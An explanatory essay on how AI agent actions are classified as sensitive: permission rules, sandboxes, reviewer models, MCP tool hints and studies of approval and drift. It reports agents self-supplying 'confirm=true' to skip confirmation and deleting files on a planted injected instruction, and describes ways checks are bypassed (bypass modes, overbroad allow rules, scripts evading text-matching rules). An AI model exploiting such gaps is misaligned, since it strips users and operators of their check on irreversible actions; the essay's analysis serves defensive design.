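# Who decides which AI agent actions count as sensitive, and how those classifications drift

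## What makes an agent's action sensitive, and what the label does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting outside the conversation, for example by running commands, moving and deleting files, sending messages and sometimes spending money. Most of these actions are harmless but a few are not, so someone has to decide which ones need a check before they run. A sensitive action is one that someone has decided to check, approve or block beforehand. A sensitivity classification is the rule, list or judgment used to decide which actions run freely, which are checked first and which are forbidden.

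People disagree about who should decide which actions are sensitive. Designers and organisations can fix the categories in advance, the user can decide when the agent is about to act, or a second AI model can judge each action in context. Current products mix all three, and the resulting classifications rarely stay as they were first set.

### From proposal to execution

*Trustworthy agents*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as a model that directs its own work in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. An agent has four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), the tools (the services it can use, such as email or a file system), and the environment (where it runs, including the data and systems it can reach from there).

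A language model only produces text, so it cannot delete anything directly. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the software around the model carries out the request. If the tool is a command line, the input might be `rm -r old-exports`, which deletes the old-exports folder and everything in it. Ordinary software can intervene before the command runs.

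Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, breaks that moment into steps. Hooks, small custom scripts, run first and can refuse the call. Deny rules then block whatever they match, and ask rules send matching calls to a person. The permission mode, a session-wide setting for how much the agent may do unasked, applies next. Allow rules, which are saved instructions, then let all actions matching a pattern run without a question. If none of these settles the call, it goes to the user as a permission prompt or to the code of the application the agent runs inside.

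In Anthropic's system, deny rules override ask rules, and ask rules override allow rules, no matter how specific each rule is. An organisation that denies every command starting with `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, therefore also blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists what is in storage, even if a narrower rule allows it.

The permission prompt stops the agent until the user approves or refuses. In Claude Code, it shows the proposed command and offers a yes, a no, and often a yes with "don't ask again" for commands of the same pattern. Choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command writes an allow rule into a settings file, and the rule normally holds for every later session in the same code repository. Approving one command this way therefore also reclassifies future commands that match the pattern. Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, so an instruction such as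 "never delete files" influences what the model attempts but does not change what Claude Code will run.

A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network and programs an agent can reach, regardless of how the model words a command. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a manual page for the coding agent Codex, separates the sandbox, which limits what a command can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the current workspace, but it needs approval to go outside the workspace or use the network. The available approval policies range from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking.

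Both products also have a bypass mode, in which the agent runs with almost no permission prompts. In Anthropic's version, deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply, and the agent still asks before running commands that would wipe the home directory or other critical folders. Users can now turn off that prompt too, with a setting whose name includes "even more dangerously". Codex's bypass mode, which has the alias `--yolo`, removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

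### One command in two places

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out some old files, and the agent proposes `rm -r old-exports`. The command deletes the folder with that name in whatever directory the agent is working in. In a scratch directory on the user's own machine, the folder holds test output that a script can produce again in a few minutes. On a drive that the user's team shares, exactly the same command would delete last year's client reports. A colleague may open them every month, and the user may not know whether anyone keeps a backup.

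Governments and vendors use varying combinations of properties to decide whether an action is sensitive. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to classify agent actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, adds the number of people harmed and whether there was consent. It also holds actions that nobody requested to a higher standard than instructed ones. For example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments without being asked is more culpable than one who does so on the client's orders.

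The shared drive is worse on all of these counts. The harm could be weeks of lost work instead of minutes, and it is more likely, since somebody probably still wants some of the files. `rm` does not use a recycle bin, so recovery depends on a backup. Other people bear the loss. Authorisation is the least clear of these counts, because "clear out some old files" plausibly covers the user's own test output, but the user may have no right to delete a colleague's reports.

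OpenAI (2025) uses "sensitive" slightly differently in its specification for model behaviour. It wants the assistant to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals", and to ask where appropriate. The danger here is that the assistant misunderstands the user. A wrong guess about what counts as "old" does little harm in the scratch directory but a great deal on the shared drive.

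Vendors classify even the deletion of scratch files differently. Many programs share `/tmp`, the standard temporary directory on Unix-like systems. OpenAI counts it as part of the Codex workspace, where Codex can delete files without approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model, called the reviewer model, approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of the user. By default, Anthropic's reviewer blocks deletions in `/tmp` that select files by wildcard or age instead of naming a specific path. A command to delete everything in `/tmp` older than a month would therefore run in Codex but be blocked in Claude Code's auto mode.

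Irreversible actions seem rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to assess 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. These are a model's estimates from partial context, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The irreversible share could well be higher in fields where mistakes are harder to undo.

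### Who can set or change the label

Suppose the shared drive is at `/Volumes/Team` on a Mac. At least seven parties can affect whether the deletion on it runs, stops or waits for an answer.

- The tool author can mark a tool as destructive, and Codex always asks before running a tool with that mark. The mark helps if the agent deletes the folder through a cloud-storage connector. It does nothing if the agent types `rm`.
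- The vendor, the company that makes the agent product, sets its defaults. Claude Code has a mode for accepting file edits automatically, and in that mode `rm` generally runs unprompted inside the working directory. Anthropic makes an exception for recursive deletions on certain mounted-drive paths, so this one would stop.
- The operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and configures it for its staff or customers, can deny `rm` outright or take bypass mode away. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows the company doing this to its own staff, with a configuration that permits only the read-only and workspace sandbox modes.
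- The user, who gives the agent its task, picks the mode, saves allow rules, and can state limits in conversation, such as "don't delete anything until I've looked".
- A reviewer model, where there is one, judges the particular case. Claude Code's blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, unless the user has specifically approved it.
- The agent affects the outcome through the command it writes and through its choice to ask first or go ahead. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want designers or operators, and not the agent, to determine when an action needs human approval.
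- The state mostly works through the other parties. Where an organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, sessions start by default in Manual mode, which asks before most edits and commands. Users can still switch to a looser mode.

### Where the layers conflict

Claude Code reads settings from four files, and an organisation can add managed settings on top. According to Anthropic, each source applies to its own set of people and projects, so contradictions are bound to arise. A denial at any level overrides permission at every other level. For example, an operator's denial of `rm` overrides a user's saved allow rule, and a user's deny rule overrides a project's allow rule. Any level can therefore tighten the classification alone, but loosening it generally requires agreement across all levels. There is at least one exception, on machines without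 managed settings or a business login, where a user-installed add-on can approve calls that a deny rule refuses.

A sandbox can override a user's rule in a way the user doesn't expect. If a user tells Claude Code to ask before every shell command and then turns on the sandbox, by default it stops asking about most commands inside the sandbox, because Anthropic means the sandbox's boundary to replace the prompt. A narrower rule, to ask before `rm` commands, still produces a prompt. Sandboxed commands can delete the agent's own working directory, so the sandbox doesn't protect the client reports if the user starts the agent inside the shared folder.

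The user and the reviewer model can also disagree. In Codex, a user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the retry goes back through review. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can deny it again if policy does not let users overrule that type of denial, and the operator's policy takes precedence over the user's. A user who owns every file in a folder might therefore have to delete it by hand.

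Limits that the user states in conversation can also be lost. Claude Code's reviewer model treats "don't delete anything until I've looked" as a reason to block, but the program does not save the sentence as a rule. The limit can disappear when the program condenses the transcript of a long session. Written rules can fail too, because they match the text of a command. A rule against `rm` does not catch a Python script that removes the same folder, and Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary.

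### When a prompt is worth showing

A simple decision rule can illustrate how the properties trade off. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, H the size of the harm, d the chance that the reviewer (a person or a model) catches it, and c the cost of interrupting. With no prompt, the expected loss is p × H. With a prompt, a share 1 − d of the harm still gets through and the interruption costs c every time, so the expected loss is p × H × (1 − d) + c. The prompt is worth showing when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

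p × H × d > c

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the two deletions differ. In the scratch directory, if p is 1%, H is ten minutes of lost work, d is 90% and c is one minute, the left side is 0.09 minutes, well below the minute that the prompt takes. On the shared drive, if p is 5% and H is forty hours, with d and c unchanged, the left side is 108 minutes. Reversibility and the number of people affected change H. Authorisation mainly changes p, since an explicit request makes it less likely that the deletion is a mistake, but it doesn't reduce a colleague's loss.

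*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, which allows a rough estimate of p. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went outside the sandbox, and a reviewer model denied 7 of those. If we assume for convenience that those seven were the harmful ones, p is about 1% at the sandbox boundary. The same reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent had overstepped. If a person did equally well and each interruption took one minute, a prompt at the boundary would be worthwhile when the harm exceeds about two hours of work. Asking about all 10,000 actions to catch the same seven would be worthwhile only above 26 hours, which is a fair measure of how much interruption the sandbox saves. If the person catches only 30% of harmful actions, the threshold at the boundary rises from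 two hours to nearly six.

The rule's main flaw is that it treats each prompt as separate. If each extra prompt reduces the attention the next one gets, d falls as prompts are added, and a prompt that passes the test alone may fail it among many others. Estimating c is also hard, because Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to full access or write overly broad allow rules, which removes checks on other actions too. H has no agreed value when the loss is permanent or falls on someone who never accepted the risk.

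### Three forms of drift

Drift is a change over time in what gets checked in practice, whether or not anyone decided on it. The most visible form is a looser written rule. Claude Code used to start in Manual mode, but Anthropic has since made auto mode the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, first on some subscription plans and then, from version 2.1.283, on all of them, with exceptions such as the HIPAA configuration. Many actions that once waited for a person now go to a reviewer model. This may or may not be a loss, depending on whether the model catches more than a user would on the hundredth prompt of the day. A user who saves an allow rule for `rm -r old-exports` also loosens a written rule, on a smaller scale.

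Practice can also change while the rule stays the same. If a user starts approving every deletion without reading the path, d drops close to zero even though the settings haven't changed. Anthropic measured a related shift in Claude Code when its default still required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed. That reading is reasonable, but the default still no longer matched the way many of them worked.

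In the remaining form of drift, the rule stays the same and people follow it, but circumstances change. For example, the user might have saved the allow rule for `old-exports` when the folder held only test output, and six months later a colleague starts filing client reports there. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a case in which an organisation lets an agent handle customer support tickets, adds a third-party scheduling component, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on the old authorisation and can reach account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time. An audit would find no changes to the settings, and the approval log would look normal, because the permission was still the one the organisation had granted.

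## The view that designers and organisations should fix the categories in advance

Before anyone gives the agent a task, an organisation can decide which actions need a check, and it is often well placed to do so. The administrator of the shared drive at `/Volumes/Team` knows that it holds client reports and whether they are backed up. A user who wants to free up disk space may know neither. The organisation also has more reason than the user to be careful, because it will have to explain any loss to its clients.

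Designers and organisations also have more time to decide than users do. A user facing a permission prompt has a half-finished task waiting on the answer, and refusing means finding another way to do the work or giving it up. Someone writing a rule in advance has no task waiting. Because the rule will cover every user and every later session, its author can spend an afternoon on a question that a user would give a few seconds.

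Fixed categories matter most when the user is the threat. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies describe an agent that installs security patches on company devices and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even when the request comes from outside the privileged IT group. Showing the insider a permission prompt would not prevent this. The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. Here, the reviewer would have to be someone other than the insider.

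### Government guidance and EU law

The agencies leave designers or operators to decide which actions need human approval, and say they should match the safeguards to an action's impact, likelihood and reversibility. Actions that should wait for approval include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. In uncertain cases, the agent should stop and escalate by default. The agencies also want explicit lists of forbidden actions that agents cannot override, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

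The agencies say what an organisation should consider but not how to weigh it. They give no scale for impact and no threshold above which approval becomes mandatory. An action that almost never goes wrong, but causes permanent damage when it does, could end up in either category. The phrase "designers or operators" also leaves open which of the two should act, so each can assume that the other has.

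Legislators can fix a category even earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, an online copy of the EU AI Act's provision on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Designers still have to work out which actions need a check, but *Article 14* settles one case itself. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, nobody may act on the result until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

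These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, Future of Life Institute online edition, 2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under the 2027 date, while one that clears out old files would normally not count as high-risk.

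### Rules that users cannot loosen

An organisation's policy only matters if the software enforces it. In Claude Code, an operator can use managed settings to prevent users from selecting auto mode or bypass mode. The operator can also set individual tools to "ask" in connectors, which link the agent to outside services such as cloud storage. Once that setting reaches a session, no mode approves those tools automatically.

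Anthropic's manual page *Choose a permission mode* lists several other actions that no mode approves automatically. These include any call that matches an explicit ask rule and any `rm` command aimed at a critical path, such as the root of the file system, a folder directly beneath it, the home directory, or the agent's working directory. The check also covers commands like `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, which deletes everything in the folder that the variable `DIR` names. If `DIR` is empty, the command deletes from the root of the disk instead. A fixed rule suits this accident because anyone can see that it is a mistake without knowing the task.

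The protection is weaker than "no mode auto-approves" suggests. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before a critical-path deletion. In `dontAsk` mode, which Anthropic intends for automated runs, it refuses. In auto mode, it sends the deletion to the reviewer model, so a person may never see it. Claude Code does reliably prevent a saved allow rule, or a custom script that runs before the call, from approving the deletion. An operator who wants a person to see every such command in auto mode needs an explicit ask rule, and one who wants the command never to run needs a deny rule. Claude Code is stricter about PowerShell's `Remove-Item`, which it refuses in every mode when the target is a system folder or the home directory.

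The critical-path list would not catch `rm -r old-exports` in the scratch directory or on the shared drive, because the folder is an ordinary subfolder in both places. A vendor's minimum protections have to suit all its customers, so they tend to cover only actions that almost nobody would want. The operator has to supply any information specific to one organisation, such as the value of last year's client reports.

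*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes approval rules that an operator built for one field. The system, PegasusAI Studio, lets researchers use coding agents to build scientific workflows and run them on shared computing clusters. Reading logs and documentation needs no approval, but submitting a workflow always does, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. Submitted jobs run under the user's own identity on computers that other people may also be waiting for.

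Asking for approval seems a modest burden for an action this large and infrequent. In one case, after a workflow that reconstructs images of a black hole failed twice, an agent found that software images were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. But most of Studio's users so far have been its developers and collaborators who already know the underlying system, so it is unclear how other researchers would respond to the rule.

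Thareja and colleagues do not yet let any class of state-changing action outside the user's project folders run unattended. Before allowing one, they would want evidence that the agent can carry it out reliably without human correction. To gather this evidence, Studio records what happens after each failed run, including whether a later run succeeded, and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The researchers had no feedback data when they wrote the paper, so the current rule is based on caution, not a measured failure rate.

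Designers can be much stricter when they know in advance what an agent will need. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses every call that would otherwise prompt someone for approval. For an automated test run, an operator can permit file reading and `npm test`, which runs the project's tests, and nearly everything else fails. It would be hard to write such a list for a task like "clear out some old files".

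### Location as the test

Designers can also classify actions by where they take effect. In PegasusAI Studio, agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but they always need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory. Thareja and colleagues worried that an unprompted write to a shell profile (a file of commands that runs whenever a terminal opens) or to the agent's own configuration could change what the agent may do next.

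Anthropic has a similar list of protected paths, which includes shell profiles, the `.git` folder and Claude Code's own settings. Users cannot approve writes to these paths in advance with a saved allow rule. However, bypass mode allows these writes, and users who are prompted about a change to Claude Code's settings can approve further changes to those settings for the rest of the session.

A sandbox extends this idea from a few special files to everything a command can reach. The designer no longer has to predict what a command will look like, because a read-only folder is protected from a Python script as well as from `rm`. Classifying actions by location also singles out few of them, since about 93% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use stayed inside the sandbox. If the designer has misjudged a command, the damage is limited to what is inside the sandbox.

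Sandboxing depends on keeping anything valuable outside the boundary. If disposable test output and irreplaceable reports sit in the same writable folder, the sandbox treats them alike. The boundary also has to cover the action. Claude Code's built-in sandbox isolates shell commands, but an agent can also send an email or refund a payment by calling a tool on another company's server, which the local sandbox does not control. For tools like these, the host application needs other information about what the call will do.

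### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A server is a program that offers tools, such as one for searching email or deleting records. A host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant, which runs the model and forwards its tool calls to the server. Since March 2025, the authors of servers have been able to attach four hints to each tool, and a post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains them:

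- `readOnlyHint` indicates that the tool does not modify its environment. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint` indicates that a modification may destroy something instead of only adding to it. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint` indicates that a repeated call with the same inputs is safe. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint` indicates that the tool deals with outside systems, whose content may be untrustworthy. The default is true.

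These defaults are deliberately cautious. If an author leaves a tool unlabelled, a host that follows the defaults should assume that the tool can change and destroy things, that repeating a call may be unsafe, and that the output may contain an attacker's text. A host might skip the prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

The hints were contentious from the start, because a malicious author can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a flag it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each host decide how much weight to give them. In practice, most hosts trust a server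 because the user installed it.

When an untrusted author mislabels a tool, wrongly marking it as read-only is worse than wrongly marking it as destructive. The first error may cause the host to skip a prompt that the user needed, while the second only adds an unnecessary prompt. A host can therefore safely accept labels from anyone if they add a check, and scrutinise only those that remove one. In Claude Code, for example, the author of an MCP tool can mark it as requiring user interaction, and saved allow rules then can't remove the prompt.

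Even honest authors are not well placed to classify their own tools, because they know the code but not where other people will use it. Deleting a record is trivial in a test database but serious in a live one. "External" might mean outside the user's machine or outside the company's network, depending on where the server runs. Authors also cannot know which other tools a user will connect, and some risks come from the combination. They may also prefer tools that rarely interrupt users, since users might abandon a tool that keeps asking for approval.

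Tool authors can also be wrong about their own code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. They found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the tools, most often because the code did not do something listed in the description. An author may mislead users deliberately, or may change the code and forget to update the description. The paper illustrates the problem with a weather tool that also saves the user's query history and reports each query to an analytics service. Its author might call it read-only in good faith, thinking only of the forecast.

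Shi and colleagues studied written descriptions, so their figure is not an error rate for the four hints. But the same people usually write both, and nothing in MCP checks either against the code.

### How many tools carry a useful label

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the hints on 98,291 tools. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 servers that listed a remote address for their tools, without running any of them. At least one tool was returned by 4,838 servers. Only 12.9% of the tools had a meaningful destructive or non-destructive label.

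Most of the other 87% of tools still had at least one hint, since only 26.0% of all tools had none. In 52.8% of the tools, the destructive hint was filled in alongside a read-only mark. The destructive hint is irrelevant for a tool that only reads, but "read-only" is itself a useful classification if it is true. The share of tools with no hints depends heavily on one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47.2%, while the share with a meaningful destructive or non-destructive label falls only slightly, to 11.7%.

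Of all the tools, 3.1% were labelled destructive and about 9.8% non-destructive. This imbalance may reflect MCP's default rather than carelessness. MCP assumes that an unlabelled tool is destructive, so a developer can leave the label off a dangerous tool without changing its classification, but has to label a harmless one to avoid the prompt. Developers therefore have most reason to write the labels that remove a check, which are also the labels a host has most reason to doubt.

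In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 registered servers that run on the user's own machine and are distributed as npm packages. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords, and only 195 started. These offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no hints. The figure was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so studies that choose well-known servers make labelling look more common than it is.

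Afsar also found that 72 of the servers with tools labelled every tool and the other 122 labelled none. This suggests that server authors mostly decide whether to use hints at all, rather than skipping individual tools that are hard to classify.

The two studies measure different things and draw on different sources. Trofimov and Novikov's 12.9% is the share of tools with one particular label that applies, while Afsar's 58.8% is the share with no labels at all. The closest figure to Afsar's is the 26.0% of remote tools without hints, or 47.2% when the dominant publisher is excluded. Some of the remaining gap may be real, since companies that host a remote service might document it better than someone who publishes a small package. Some may come from selection, because the remote census includes only servers that responded and Afsar's sample includes only those that started without passwords.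 Neither study checked whether the labels were correct.

### When server and host leave the check to each other

Even an accurate label has no effect unless a host acts on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied both sides in November 2026. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry, taking the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 at random from the rest. Because they read the source code instead of running it, their sample includes servers that would never have started for Afsar. They concentrated on destructive tools, which they defined as those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models classified the tools, and human annotators who rechecked 60 of them agreed on the type of confirmation for 58.

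An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server. About 70% had neither a confirmation step nor a label marking them as destructive, and about 20% had only the label. The split between those two groups is very uncertain (the 95% interval for the unlabelled group is 43% to 88%), but the combined figure is more certain (82% to 95%). Most of the remaining tools asked for a confirmation that the agent could supply itself, for example by adding `confirm=true` to its call.

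In a test with one model, the agent added `confirm=true` on its first attempt in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it and without consulting the user. The user had requested the deletion, so the outcome was harmless. In other runs, Yao and colleagues planted an instruction in the data the agent read, telling it to delete a second note that the user had not mentioned. Models that tried to delete this note often set the flag themselves, even when the planted text did not mention the flag, and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts. Such a flag leaves the decision with the agent, which the six agencies advise against.

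The hosts were little better. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. By default, 32 of them, including all 16 kits, had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call. Seven prompted the user, one used a language model to decide, and one, OpenAI's Codex, used the tool's labels. A destructive label made no difference in 39 of the hosts, because the 32 without an approval step ignored it and the seven that prompted the user would have done so anyway.

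Each side has an excuse for leaving confirmation to someone else. A server for QGIS, a mapping program, has its confirmation turned off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". The makers of software kits leave approval to whoever builds the application. One database server sends the user a confirmation request through the host before dropping a database, but it goes ahead if the host cannot pass the request on. Several widely used hosts neither pass on such requests nor send their own, so on those hosts the server drops the database without anyone's approval.

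Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool with each of the 25 applications and estimated how often the call would run without enforced approval. They also estimated the effect of three changes.

| Default behaviour | Destructive call runs unapproved | Server refuses the call | User asked about a tool that is not destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
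| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Destructive tools refuse unless a person answers the server | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The third row is equivalent to hosts following MCP's cautious defaults. This would remove most of the gap without server authors adding any labels, but users would have to answer prompts about most of the harmless tools in the sample that looked destructive. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their authors had labelled read-only or non-destructive. The last row is safe but impractical, because most hosts cannot pass on the server's question. The server also cannot detect when the user has already approved a call through the host, so it would refuse some calls that the user had just approved.

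These percentages count combinations of software, not actual use, so a rarely used host weighs as much as a popular one. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the 60.7% to 47.5%. The figures also describe defaults, which operators can change. Still, they are a serious problem for the view that designers and organisations should decide, because several designers could have decided here and most left it to someone else. Yao and colleagues advise application developers to configure an approval step themselves. That seems right, since only the developer can see both which tools are connected and whether anyone will be asked to approve their use.

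### Fixed lists and context

Critics of fixed categories point out that a list cannot account for the context of an action. `rm -r old-exports` is the same command whether it runs on the scratch disk or the shared drive, and a deletion tool keeps the same label whichever records the agent deletes. The six agencies partly agree, warning that static permission checks often miss the context of an agent's decisions. They recommend checking authorisation at every request so that the agent does not rely on an old approval.

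Defenders can reply that a fixed rule can still take present facts into account. An operator could write a hook that lets `rm` run only if the folder has a backup from the past day. The operator fixes the condition in advance, and the software checks it each time. This works for any context that someone anticipated and that a program can look up. It does not help with facts that exist only in the conversation or in a colleague's head, such as whether "old" was meant to include last year's reports. How well fixed categories work therefore depends largely on how much of the relevant context can be anticipated and looked up. That is probably most of the context when protecting audit logs or system folders, but it may be very little when tidying a shared folder.

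Fixed rules are also predictable. An operator can test a deny rule today and expect the same result tomorrow, however the user phrases the request. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page may cause the model to attempt a forbidden command, but the rule still applies. An auditor can read the rules without running the agent, compare them with last year's version and ask who approved each change. After an accident, investigators can establish whether the software failed to apply a rule or nobody had written one, which makes it easier to say who was responsible.

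Even a predictable rule can stop too many harmless actions, which gives users a reason to write broad allow rules that undo it. And under most of the rules described here, from Studio's check on workflow submission to MCP's defaults in a host that follows them, the designer decides only that the user must be asked before an action runs. The user still decides whether to allow it.

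## The view that the user should decide at the moment of action

The user knows things that no rule written in advance can contain. If a user asks an agent to "clear out some old files" and it proposes `rm -r old-exports`, only the user can say whether "old" meant last month's test output or everything from before the summer. Claude Code users often interrupt the agent to supply this kind of knowledge. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic analyzed, the most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction.

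The user also has the authority to settle whether the folder should be deleted, because people are entitled to throw away their own files. A designer or a reviewer model can only estimate what the user wants. Users have a reason to look carefully, since they usually bear much of the loss if their answer is wrong. And they can judge actions that few organisations would have a rule for, such as an agent's proposal to decline a wedding invitation because it clashes with a dental appointment.

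These arguments are weaker when the action affects other people. On the shared drive, colleagues would lose the client reports, and the user can't consent on their behalf.

Some experimental evidence supports asking case by case. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action, and another left the decisions to a model. A third group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The group that decided case by case blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreach than the group with standing rules (95% interval 8 to 32).

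The rule-setters left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, 133 had a participant's approval. Yan compared three whole designs, so it isn't clear why this group approved so much more. Even the case-by-case group seems to have let through around 40% of the overreach. But participants were judging a task that someone else had set, so they lacked the private knowledge of their own intentions that makes asking users attractive.

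### How one answer becomes a rule

In Claude Code, the prompt for `npm test` includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. In terms of the rule p × H × d > c, a user who picks this option estimates the chance and size of harm for the command on the screen, but gives up the check on every command that matches the pattern.

How much this matters depends on the width of the saved rule.

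| What the user exempts | What then runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| `rm -r old-exports` | That command, in whichever folder the agent is working |
| Every `rm` command | Almost any deletion, apart from critical paths such as the home directory |
| Every `python` command | Any Python program the agent writes, including one that deletes files |
| Every shell command | Nearly anything the user's own account can do |

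A rule for `python` permits almost everything in practice, though it appears to cover only one program. Such rules are common. Anthropic gives the similar example of `devbox run`, which starts other commands inside a development environment. A rule for `devbox run *` also permits `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the contents of the current folder.

Claude Code has some protection against rules that are wider than the user realises. It offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. In auto mode, it also suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, but they apply again when the user leaves that mode. However, approving a chain of commands can save up to five rules at once.

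Products also differ in how long an approval lasts and how much it covers. In Claude Code, an approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, but an approval to run a shell command persists. Codex saves an approval as a rule in a file that belongs to the user, not the project, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, so an exemption granted in one project also applies in the user's other projects. Codex may also suggest which commands the rule should cover, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully. In the code editor VS Code, users can approve the exact command, commands that share a prefix, or all commands, and can apply the approval to this session, this workspace or always, according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*.

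A narrow approval that lasts one session seems the best default. The user would have to answer one extra prompt per session for each command, but would get to decide again after a colleague had started filing client reports in `old-exports`.

### Watching instead of approving

Many users stop answering approval prompts. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code users with 750 sessions used full automatic approval roughly twice as often as new users. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

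Anthropic concludes that people move from approving steps to watching the work. New users rarely need to interrupt, because they have already approved each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this reading and describes oversight as changing form, not disappearing. The reading is at least compatible with Anthropic's internal results. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own users' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Software also suits this style of supervision, because a developer can run the tests and compare versions before releasing anything, and a failed test may well reveal more than reading forty commands one by one.

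It's also possible that experienced users check less. The interruption figure appears to leave out refusals at a prompt, which are the main way a new user intervenes, so it doesn't show that intervention rose overall. The reasons for interrupting don't suggest much guarding against danger either. After supplying missing context or corrections, the most common reason was that the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Others were that the user had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step personally (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

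Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations for the trends. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the default at the time pushed new users towards approving each step. Experienced users may also differ from new users in other ways. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was a very heavy user and may have wanted more automation from the start.

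Customers' own agents show a similar pattern. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model-generated estimates sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Supervising every step of a long task is harder, but long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong.

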